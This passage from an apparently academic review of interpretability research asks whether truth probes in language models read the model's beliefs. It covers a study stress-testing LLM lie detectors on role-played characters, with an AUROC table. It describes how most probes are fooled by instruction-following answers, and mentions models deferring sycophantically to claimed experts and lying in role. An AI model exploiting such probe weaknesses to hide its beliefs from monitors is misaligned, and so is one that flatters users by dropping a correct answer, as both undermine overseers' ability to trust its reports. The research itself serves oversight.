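The political and conversational results suggest that a truth score tracks what the model treats as correct in its current role. A defender of the belief reading can reply that a role-playing model may separately represent what it holds true, and that most probes fail to find this representation. The results on historical characters give this reply some support, and von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested it more directly in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*.

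The study's dataset contains 8,916 answers from three models. Half came from the ordinary assistant and half from the same model playing one of 15 characters, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician or a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. The study defines the model's default belief as the answer the assistant consistently gives when it has no incentive to lie, and the dataset includes only questions on which that answer was correct.

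A probe could separate these answers just by detecting the system prompt. The researchers therefore also put both answers after the same role prompt and tested whether the probe still ranked the correct one higher. The table gives the AUROC for four probes in Llama 3.3 70B.

| Probe's training data | Each answer after its own prompt | Both answers after the role prompt | Correct answer breaks an instruction |
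|---|---|---|---|
| Plain true and false statements | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.07 |
| The same statements in chat format | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Chat statements plus forced wrong answers | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

In the test behind the last column, the model had to give its answer in square brackets. The researchers put the correct sum in round brackets and an incorrect one in square brackets. Most existing probes scored the incorrect sum higher, so they were apparently sensitive to whether an answer followed instructions. In ordinary training data, true answers usually also follow instructions, so training does not require a probe to distinguish the two.

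The new probe in the last row was also trained on examples in which a system prompt told the model to answer a question incorrectly. The researchers inserted both the correct and the incorrect answer and labelled each according to the facts. The model gave the incorrect answer more than 99% of the two answers' combined probability. A direction that measured compliance or likelihood would have failed on these examples, so training had to produce a different one. That direction ranked correct answers above the characters' answers almost perfectly, and its AUROC stayed at 0.90 or higher in all three models.

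This is good evidence that information about the default answer remains in the activations while the model plays a role. It doesn't show that the model uses this information as a belief, because the researchers didn't steer along the new direction. The probe may also have its own confounds. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe did almost perfectly on all three of the study's tests for known confounds, yet its AUROC was 0.17 when both answers followed the role prompt.

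Ying and colleagues' results on deference to users support the same conclusion. They collected cases in which the model changed its answer to match that of a user who claimed relevant expertise. Probes trained on the five types of truth barely beat chance at detecting these changes, but a probe trained on all the data together did well. The activations therefore differ between deferring and keeping the original answer. It is less clear that the changed answer is a lie, because an expert's opinion is evidence and may have changed the model's credence.

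The conversational reversals are the main evidence against the separate-record view. Lampinen and colleagues also trained their probe on reversed answers, but its verdicts still flipped. Both studies included Gemma 3 27B, so the choice of model can't explain their different results. Von Klinski and colleagues used a wider range of training examples, read the token at the end of the answer, and tested only single questions after a short role prompt. A long conversation might overwrite the record, or Lampinen and colleagues' probe might have missed it. Running the newer probe on the same conversations would help decide between them.

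The separate record is harder to define for claims on which the evidence is divided. The default belief is the assistant's answer, and the assistant is itself one role among others, shaped by chat training. One could apply the newer probe to the 360 political statements in both political roles. If the scores stayed close to those the probe gives with no role, the model would be keeping the assistant's verdict while arguing for a different one. This wouldn't show that the assistant's verdict on the minimum wage was correct, or that the model held it as confidently as the score implied.
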